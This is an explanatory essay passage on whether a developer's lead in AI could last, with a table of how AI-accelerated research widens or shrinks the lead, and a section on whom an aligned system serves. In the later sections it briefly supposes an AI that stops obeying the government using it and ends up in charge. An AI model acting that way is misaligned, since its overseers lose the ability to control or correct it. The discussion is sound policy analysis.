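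A developer that wants to stop others from building dangerous systems has to do it before they catch up. In May 2026 Anthropic estimated that the United States led China in AI by at least several months, and thought tighter controls on chips and distillation might extend the lead to 12 to 24 months. The measured gap is six or seven months. A single company has much less time, because its closest competitors are other American companies. If a developer uses a six-month lead to make its system safe, as Amodei's plan for pacing implies, it has no time left to stop everyone else.

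It is also unclear what kind of lead would count. Bauschard points out that a better model doesn't by itself produce drones, factories or trained soldiers, and that a country could lead in one of these while trailing in another. Closing a gap of a few points on a benchmark is much easier than matching a working weapon.

AI that speeds up AI research could make a lead much longer or much shorter. Suppose the leader builds a system that multiplies the speed of its research, and the follower has an equivalent system six months later. By then the leader has moved on. The time the follower needs to reach the point where the leader now stands is

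months needed = 6 × leader's speed-up / follower's speed-up

| Leader's speed-up | Follower's speed-up | Leader's progress in the six months, at the old speed | Months the follower needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 5 times | 30 months' worth | 6 |
| 5 times | 2 times | 30 months' worth | 15 |
| 2 times | 5 times | 12 months' worth | 2.4 |

In the first row, the follower is still six months behind, but the difference in capability is five times as large as before and might be decisive. In the second, the follower has fewer chips to run its AI researchers on, so it falls further behind. Anthropic expects something like this, because more computing power allows more experiments, which lead to better algorithms and better AI researchers. In the third, the leader holds back for safety and the follower doesn't. Theft could erase the lead in any of these cases if the thief got the leader's latest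 system and had enough chips to use it.

So far the speed-up seems closer to twofold than fivefold. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. NPR reports that this raised concerns about how close companies were to having AI build its own successors. Faster research would not speed everything up equally. Anyone hoping to control the world's computing power would still have to build and deploy equipment and deal with people who resisted.

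### Aligned with whom?

An aligned system pursues the goals its developers and users intend, which others may not share. Anthropic wants democracies to keep a large lead so that they can set the rules for AI and negotiate with China from strength. If a system served this purpose perfectly, Anthropic would consider it well aligned, but Beijing would see it as a serious threat. Washington would feel just as threatened by a Chinese system that served the Communist Party equally well.

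Bauschard also points out that Amodei fears losing control of advanced AI, yet treats it as a tool that obeys governments when he discusses China. AI could be obedient at some times, or in some systems, and not in others. But a government that uses a powerful system to suppress its rivals relies on that system to stay obedient afterwards. Rendall and colleagues warn that if it didn't, the AI itself might end up in charge.

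Bostrom proposed in *Superintelligence* that anyone who builds such a system should do so only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. If rivals believed a developer's promise to do this, they would have less reason to race or attack. But they would need evidence, and the best evidence would come from examining how the developer had trained the system and what it did in tests. The more the developer let them see, the more it would also help them build their own system.
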